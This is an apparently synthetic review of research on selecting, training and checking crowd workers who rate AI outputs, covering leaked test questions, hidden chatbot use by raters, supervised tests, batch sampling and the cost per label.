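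Christoforaki and Ipeirotis built a system to find and replace leaked questions. A program searches the web for unusual word sequences from each question. When it finds a match, an editor checks whether the page contains the question and its answer. Leaked questions then become practice material. Test takers had little more than a minute per question, so a leak was useful only if they could find it quickly.

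Some leaks never appear on a public page, so the system also looks for questions whose discrimination has fallen, meaning that they no longer separate able people from the rest. It measures ability by people's total test scores and by their wages three months later. Wages are better for detecting cheating because someone who has obtained one answer has often obtained others. Correct answers to a leaked question may therefore still correlate with high total scores, but they won't correlate with high wages. Test questions are less closely related to wages than to total scores, though, so the wage check needs more test takers.

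Editors kept up the supply by turning threads from the programming site Stack Overflow into new multiple-choice questions. Each new question first appeared in a real test without counting towards the score. When the system judged questions by wages, it accepted 89% of the new ones and 87% of those that experts had written for the existing tests. The new questions cost $3 to $5 each, so a fresh ten-question test would cost about $40, as much as paying 20 people $2 each to take it. Christoforaki and Ipeirotis did not measure whether fresh questions reduced cheating. Test questions for people who rate AI outputs would probably cost more, because several judges have to agree on each answer.

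### When a chatbot takes the test

Raters can use a chatbot to answer test questions that have never leaked. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 44 had noticed some that came from a chatbot. The share was 60% among those with more than five years of experience, which suggests that others had missed such answers. Evaluating the output of AI models was the most common purpose of these researchers' crowd studies.

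Estimates of how many workers use chatbots vary widely. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) cites a finding that 34% of people on a major platform said they had used one for open-ended questions. In Xu and Malkin's three Prolific groups, nobody admitted it. They based their estimates on copying and pasting as well as on what people reported, but could not confirm who had used a chatbot. All these figures concern written answers. A rater who only clicks on the better of two replies has nothing to paste, so the same methods would catch fewer people.

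Ordinary quality checks offer limited protection against chatbot use. Velutharambath and colleagues cite work showing that AI-generated answers can pass standard checks, and Xu and Malkin found that three current chatbots all answered their comprehension question correctly. Speed is not a reliable sign of chatbot use either. Many of the researchers in the survey treated very fast work as evidence of a chatbot, but the participants Xu and Malkin suspected of using one took a median of about ten minutes, compared with six for everyone else. That difference could be due to chance.

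Chatbots change what a difficult item measures. A hard question used to require skill or effort, and people with neither tended to fail. If a model can answer the question, someone who copies it into a chatbot doesn't need either. Their chance of success depends on the model's ability, so making items harder for people can make the selection worse.

Suppose a fifth of candidates answer every item with a chatbot that is right 95% of the time, and passing requires at least eight correct answers out of ten. If the items are so easy that the other candidates are also right 95% of the time, chatbot users make up 20% of those admitted. Their share rises to 32% if the others are right 75% of the time, and to 60% if the others are right only 60% of the time, because most people who work alone then fail.

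Models already do better than many human raters on the kinds of judgement described above. The best system in *Beyond Prompts* picked the better translation 69.3% of the time, slightly more often than the in-house assessors and far more often than the campaign annotators. In the study of emotional support, two models' endorsement scores agreed with the trained raters' average with kappas of 0.63 and 0.65, compared with 0.41 for the lay raters' average. A test of spotting endorsement would therefore be easier for a chatbot than for most of the people taking it.

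Some evidence suggests that simple tests still work. In Xu and Malkin's survey, 67% of suspected chatbot users answered the multiple-choice comprehension question correctly, compared with 91% of the others. Since the chatbots got it right, Xu and Malkin think that these people used them only for writing and clicked through the rest carelessly. But with those pass rates, passing the check multiplies the odds that someone is working unaided by only 1.35. Everyone could also continue the survey whatever they answered, whereas a test that decides who gets paid work gives people more reason to use a chatbot on every item.

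A worker who passes on a good model's answer may do no harm if the requester only wants an accurate label, though the requester could have bought that answer for less. But if the requester wants to learn what people prefer, or to check a model judge against human judgement, such labels are useless for that purpose, however accurate they look.

### Fresh items, supervised tests and interviews

New questions help against leaked answers but not against chatbots, which can answer them as easily as old ones. A requester could look for questions that models get wrong, but would have to recheck them with each new model. Experts may also disagree on such questions, which would make the answer key less reliable.

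The easiest measure is to ask people not to use AI. On Prolific, Xu and Malkin found no suspected use among 50 people who had been asked and four cases among 50 who had not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When they blocked copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, suspected use fell from 84% to roughly 28%, which they consider a minimum. But 29% of participants now gave useless answers, such as "yes" to a question that asked for an explanation.

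Of the 44 surveyed researchers who had noticed chatbot answers, about 30 had taken precautions, most often warnings and attention checks. The precautions may still have reduced chatbot use, since we can't tell from the survey how many more workers would have used a chatbot without them.

A supervised test, in which someone watches the candidate or controls the computer, should make difficulty useful again, because the candidate has to do the work. The evidence for this is thin. Before their main study, Xu and Malkin ran an in-person pilot with 88 students and did not see some habits that were common online, such as visiting other websites during the survey. But student volunteers are a different pool from people who do surveys for money, and the researchers had told each student whether to use a chatbot.

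In an interview, the requester can ask candidates to explain their answers, which is hard for someone who copied them. The 13 professional translators in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* had passed an editing test that required fact-checking, followed by an interview. They marked 4.66 errors per passage, compared with 3.34 for the in-house evaluators, and took more than twice as long. But they also had professional training and used a more detailed rubric, so it is unclear how much the interview contributed to the difference. A person who passes a supervised test or an interview may still use a chatbot later, when working alone.

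Both measures cost far more per candidate than an automatic test, so a new test for every task is hard to afford. If an hour of supervised testing costs $40 per candidate and half the candidates pass, the cost is $80 per person admitted. That is a lot for a single afternoon of rating, but it falls to $8 per task if the same result admits the person to ten tasks.

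## Testing once compared with training and checking throughout

Instead of using a costly entry test, a requester could admit more people, train them and check their work as it comes in. Whether the test is still worth using depends on how quickly the requester can tell from the work who is good at it, and on how much training improves people who start badly.

### The first five tasks

In *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, Hata and colleagues analysed about nine million annotations that Mechanical Turk workers made over periods of three to nine months. Workers described parts of pictures, wrote questions and answers about them, or checked other workers' questions and answers. Among people who completed at least 100 tasks, average accuracy fell from 97.9% to 96.6% on descriptions and from 88.4% to 87.5% on questions. Checkers became about a quarter faster without becoming less accurate.

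Because workers were so steady, their early work predicted their later work well. For the question-writing task, the researchers used each person's accuracy on the first five tasks to predict accuracy on the last tenth. The average error was 3.4 percentage points, compared with 6.9 when they predicted average accuracy for everyone. If both sets of errors follow a bell curve, halving them implies a correlation of about 0.87, far above the 0.3 to 0.5 that employers hope for from a selection test.

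The five-task sample was much longer than most qualification tests. Each task produced 14 question-answer pairs, so the prediction was based on 70 pairs and about 20 minutes of work. Three other workers then voted on whether each pair was correct. The researchers aimed to pay $6 an hour. At that rate, the five tasks cost $2 and the votes another $1.26 before fees, and the requester could keep the good pairs.

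The prediction covered only people who went on to complete at least 200 tasks, probably about 70 people, so it may work less well for those who leave early. It also applied only within one kind of task. Twenty-five people did at least 100 tasks of all three kinds, but Hata and colleagues did not compare their accuracy across kinds. The result therefore supports a short paid trial of the real work, but does not show whether a test for one task would suit another.

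Hata and colleagues also ran an experiment to see whether people do only as well as they must. They had 1,134 workers check descriptions of pictures, and hid three items with known answers among the 58 in each task. They randomly set each worker's required score at 96% or 70% of the last 30 hidden items, and showed only half of the workers the requirement and their own score. Average accuracy was between 93.3% and 95.2% in all four groups, and neither the level of the requirement nor whether workers could see it had a significant effect. But of the 267 workers who could see a 96% requirement, 200 stopped after falling below it.

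Many of those 200 were probably adequate workers. The requirement allowed one mistake in 30, but a worker with a long-run accuracy of 95.5%, the median in a pilot, would make at least two mistakes in 39% of such runs. The strict, visible standard thus drove away three-quarters of the group with little or no gain in accuracy.

Workers also screen themselves out when no standard is set. In Kummerfeld's experiment, 657 workers opened a task to mark entities in a document and left without finishing, three times as many as completed it. More workers left the groups whose remaining members did best.

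### Selecting people or changing the process

Mitra, Hutto and Gilbert (2015), in *Comparing Person- and Process-centric Strategies for Obtaining Quality Data*, compared ways of improving crowd work in 34 conditions. In each condition, 40 workers each labelled 50 items, giving 68,000 annotations overall. The first experiment used three tasks: estimating how many people were in a picture, rating the sentiment of a tweet and finding the word that did not belong in a list. Some groups of workers faced no requirements. Others had to pass a common platform filter, pass a reading test, complete training, or do both the reading test and the training. Half of the groups could also earn a bonus for matching the majority.

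The same reading test was reused for every task, even estimating the size of a crowd in a photograph. It had one undergraduate-level paragraph and five questions, and workers had to answer four correctly. The training explained the rules of one task with examples and then required eight correct labels out of ten, so it included a test matched to the task.

On the harder tasks, accuracy ranged from 55% to 80% without any requirements and from 65% to 90% with screening or training. Bonuses made little difference to people who had passed either the screening or the training. Mitra and colleagues credit both the reading test and the training but do not rank them.

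They report effect sizes as Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one, and V was no higher than 0.3 for any pair of conditions. Their test statistics imply an overall V of 0.08 when the majority's answer counts as correct and 0.05 when the experts' answer does. If average accuracy was about 75%, a typical condition differed from that average by 3.5 percentage points in the first case and 2.2 in the second. The tests assume that a worker's 50 labels are independent. If these workers differed from one another as much as those who marked disease names, correcting for this would divide the test statistics by about 2.6, and the overall differences would still be well beyond chance.

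Mitra and colleagues conclude that selecting and preparing people works better than changing the process, such as by offering elaborate bonuses or having workers judge one another's answers. Their evidence for this comparison is weaker. The second experiment compared four such schemes on a harder task, judging the credibility of tweets, but everyone in it had already passed the reading test and the training. A bonus for matching the majority produced the most agreement with the majority, but no scheme significantly raised agreement with the three librarians who served as experts.

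The study supports reusing a general test, because the reading test seems to have helped with tasks that hardly resembled it. But Mitra and colleagues give no pass rates, so the test's strictness may explain part of the benefit, as it may in the cattle experiment.

### Training raters of AI outputs

In *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour*, Badawi, Olatosi and colleagues (2026) measured raters before and after training. They wanted to know whether chatbots' replies to people seeking emotional support encouraged dependence. Seven graduate students in psychology made about 400 judgements each, attended a workshop on their disagreements and then did a second round. The table shows each student's agreement with an answer key supplied by three clinical experts.

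| Rater | Before the workshop | After the workshop |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | 81.2% | 82.8% |
| R2 | 76.6% | 80.2% |
| R3 | 72.7% | 78.7% |
| R4 | 75.6% | 76.4% |
| R5 | 70.8% | 78.6% |
| R6 | 68.3% | 76.1% |
| R7 | 69.9% | 69.0% |

Badawi and colleagues dropped R7 and report an average gain of 4.6 points for the other six, but the average is 3.8 with R7 included. If they had used the first round as an entry test and rejected the lowest scorer, they would have kept R7 and lost R6, who ended up level with R4. A test given before training cannot show who is able to learn the rubric, as a test given afterward can.

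The workshop may not have caused the whole gain. There was no comparison group that skipped the workshop, and the second round used different items, which could have been easier. Each score also has a standard error of about two points, so the smaller changes could be due to chance.

The main rating work cost $6,528. Training and reliability workshops cost another $1,500, or $250 for each rater kept, and the experts' own calibration and the manual cost $2,500. This preparation added 61% to the cost of the main work, but replacing specialists who start badly might cost more.

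Preparation can take much less work. For *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026), three contractors scored the same five conversations with voice assistants, discussed the differences in their scores with a moderator and then scored 209 recordings. They went straight from the discussion to the 209 recordings, so the discussion's effect on their scoring is unknown.

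Raters can still disagree widely after a lot of training. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026) describes a semester of training, with homework and group discussion, for annotators who labelled evaluative language. Their agreement was still too low for the labels to be reliable training data. The researchers suspect that labelling whole sentences was a mistake, and none of the annotators was a native English speaker. More practice with the same instructions would not solve either problem.

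### Checking batches of preference data

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) combined an entry test with checks throughout the work. Their raters labelled answers as safe or unsafe and ranked them separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. About 200 candidates took the test, and the 70 who matched at least 90% of the researchers' answer key got the job. The vendor's staff reviewed each finished batch, then the researchers sampled at least 10% of it and accepted the batch only if they agreed with at least 90% of the labels. Two researchers had to approve any rejection.

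The reliability of this check depends on batch size, which Dai and colleagues don't give. If the researchers check 20 labels from a batch of 200, a batch with a true agreement rate of 80% has a 21% chance of passing. If they check 50 labels from a batch of 500, that chance falls to 5%, but they would still reject 38% of batches with a true rate of exactly 90%.

Dai and colleagues did not demand complete agreement, which would have been unrealistic and too expensive and could have added the researchers' own biases to the data. Even 90% agreement is hard to reach on preferences. Two OpenAI researchers comparing summaries agreed only 73% of the time, so most of their batches would have failed a 90% threshold.

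*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) examines this problem using estimates of how likely people are to prefer each answer in several datasets. Expert checks misjudged raters more often in a dataset where most of these probabilities were close to 50%. If careful raters choose the more popular answer 90% of the time, two of them will agree on 82% of pairs, while someone guessing will agree with either of them on 50%. About 17 checks are then enough to tell a careful rater from a guesser fairly reliably. If careful raters choose the more popular answer only 60% of the time, two of them will agree on 52% of pairs, and telling them from guessers that reliably takes more than 5,000 checks.

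Requesters can avoid this by checking only clear cases. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) describes an experiment in which 90 people on Prolific chose one answer from each pair. Some check items contained an explicit instruction, such as to select the first option. Others were ordinary pairs on which a reward model was very confident. The researchers compared people who got every check item right with people who missed at least one. The two groups' accuracy on the rest of the work differed more when the check items were ordinary pairs.

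This is a reason to make checks resemble the work, as a matched test does. But the reward model was trained on other people's choices, so a rater with unusual tastes might fail some of its "clear" pairs.

The paper's mathematical model assumes that raters reduce their effort to the minimum that passes the checks. Hata and colleagues did not see this, since workers who knew that 70% was enough still averaged 93.6%. But checking a picture takes seconds, and raters are probably more tempted to skim when each item is a pair of long answers.

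Checks can measure attention and the quality of explanations instead of agreement. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) asked people in five countries to choose the AI answers they personally preferred, so no choice could be wrong. Everyone began with ten training tasks that had the same structure as the main work. About 9% were attention tests, in which only one of the four answers was relevant to the prompt. People also explained their choices in writing, and auditors graded a sample of the explanations. A group of 500 could start the main work only after it passed at least 85% of its attention tests and at least 85% of its explanations were rated medium or high.

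During the main work, people had to explain 28% of their choices. The researchers removed anyone who repeatedly gave poor explanations or seemed to be pasting them or writing them with AI. They removed more than 350 people in all, and the final dataset includes 3,603 people.

These checks limited who could take part, because the auditors needed explanations in English. People in Brazil, France, India and Italy had to know some English, although they didn't need it to judge answers in their own language. The researchers think this made it harder to recruit people with less education.

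### What screening costs per label

The screening by Zhang and colleagues selected 12 workers who agreed well with one another but not with experts. It cost $514, or $42.80 per selected worker, with $280 spent on the qualification test and $234 on the hour-long second stage.

Suppose each of the 12 workers labels 200 items in every later task. The table shows the screening cost per label as the number of tasks grows. The last column assumes that a third of the remaining workers drop out of each task, because only eight of the 12 finished the next task that Zhang and colleagues gave them.

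| Later tasks | Everyone stays | A third drop out each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 cents | 32 cents |
| 3 | 7 cents | 15 cents |
| 5 | 4 cents | 12 cents |
| 10 | 2 cents | 11 cents |

With these dropouts, the average worker would complete only two tasks, no matter how many the requester offered. Most of the saving from reuse would come from the first few tasks, and keeping workers would matter as much as having more tasks to give them.

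The $42.80 also depends on low pay for the qualification test, which paid $1 and took about half an hour. At the second stage's rate of $7.50 an hour, the cost per selected worker would have been $107, including Amazon's fees.

### What screening costs workers

The usual filter on approved tasks costs a requester almost nothing, but new workers lose income while they qualify. Kummerfeld estimates that reaching 5,000 approved tasks takes 2.25 months, which is nearly 200 hours at the 20 hours a week the calculation assumes, although the abstract calls this full-time effort. If newcomers earn the site's median wage during that time instead of the median for tasks with this filter, each loses about $310.

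An approval record works like a reused test that takes months to complete, since many requesters rely on it for many kinds of task. It is not a very good test, because its link with quality differed between Kummerfeld's two tasks. Kummerfeld concludes that requesters could lower the minimum number of approved tasks to 2,500 without losing much quality. He would prefer that they use a short paid task with few or no entry requirements and let only people who do well continue.

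Applicants for AI training work face similar burdens. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a Communications Workers of America report on data workers in the United States, lists unpaid training time, waiting for work and unclear evaluation criteria among the workers' problems.

Passing an assessment may also lead to very little work. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese article whose title means "Their new job is to teach AI to replace them", describes a writer it calls Katya. She passed an interview with an AI program at Mercor, a company that sells training data, and started writing prompts and rubrics for what she considered good pay. The project stopped after two days, and a supervisor later announced that it was cancelled.

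A few days later, Mercor offered her a different job, rating chatbot conversations. An introductory call would follow 45 minutes after she signed the contract, which left little time for another assessment. If her first interview counted for both jobs, she avoided a second one, but she could still lose the work.

### A reused filter followed by a short trial

A requester can use a cheap general test to remove most unsuitable applicants, then give the rest a paid trial of the new task. The table compares this two-step plan with using either step alone when each plan admits a tenth of applicants. It uses the prices Zhang and colleagues paid, $1.40 for a test and $9 for an hour of work, including fees. It assumes a validity of 0.3 for the test and 0.7 for the trial. The trial's figure is somewhat below the 0.87 implied by Hata and colleagues' predictions.

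| Plan | Cost per person admitted, one task | Cost per person and task, five tasks | Expected gain in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reused test that admits 10% | $14 | $2.80 | 0.53 |
| Reused test that admits 20%, then a trial that admits half | $32 | $20.80 | 0.95 |
| Trial for everyone that admits 10% | $90 | $90 | 1.23 |

The combined plan achieves about three-quarters of the gain from giving everyone a trial. It costs about a third as much on one task and less than a quarter as much over five tasks. The five-task figures assume that the same people remain available.

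Adding a trial to the reused test costs $18 per person and task. If accuracy varies by about eight points between workers, the trial raises average accuracy by about 3.3 points. At 22.5 cents a label and 200 labels per person, the same $18 could instead buy 40% more labels. If people who pass only the reused test are 80% accurate and make independent errors, the majority of three would be right 89.6% of the time. The trial would raise this to about 92.6%, and the extra labels would raise it to about 92.4%.

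The two options are therefore about equal at 200 labels per person. The trial is better when each person does more, and extra labels are better when each does much less. The trial also has an advantage when people make the same mistakes, because more votes cannot correct them. Keeping the labels from the trial favours it too, because this reduces its real cost.

The combined plan suits an open marketplace where careless applicants are common and the requester plans to use the same people for several tasks. With specialists or experienced staff, there are few careless people for the first filter to remove, so the money is better spent on training followed by a trial. The trial needs a reliable way to mark the work. If careful people disagree about most of the items, the requester should score attention, use of the rubric and factual errors, but not preferences.

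Neither step guarantees later effort, and people working at home can use a chatbot for both. Hidden checks during the work are still necessary, but if workers are as steady as those Hata and colleagues studied, a requester can make these checks less frequent for people who have done well.
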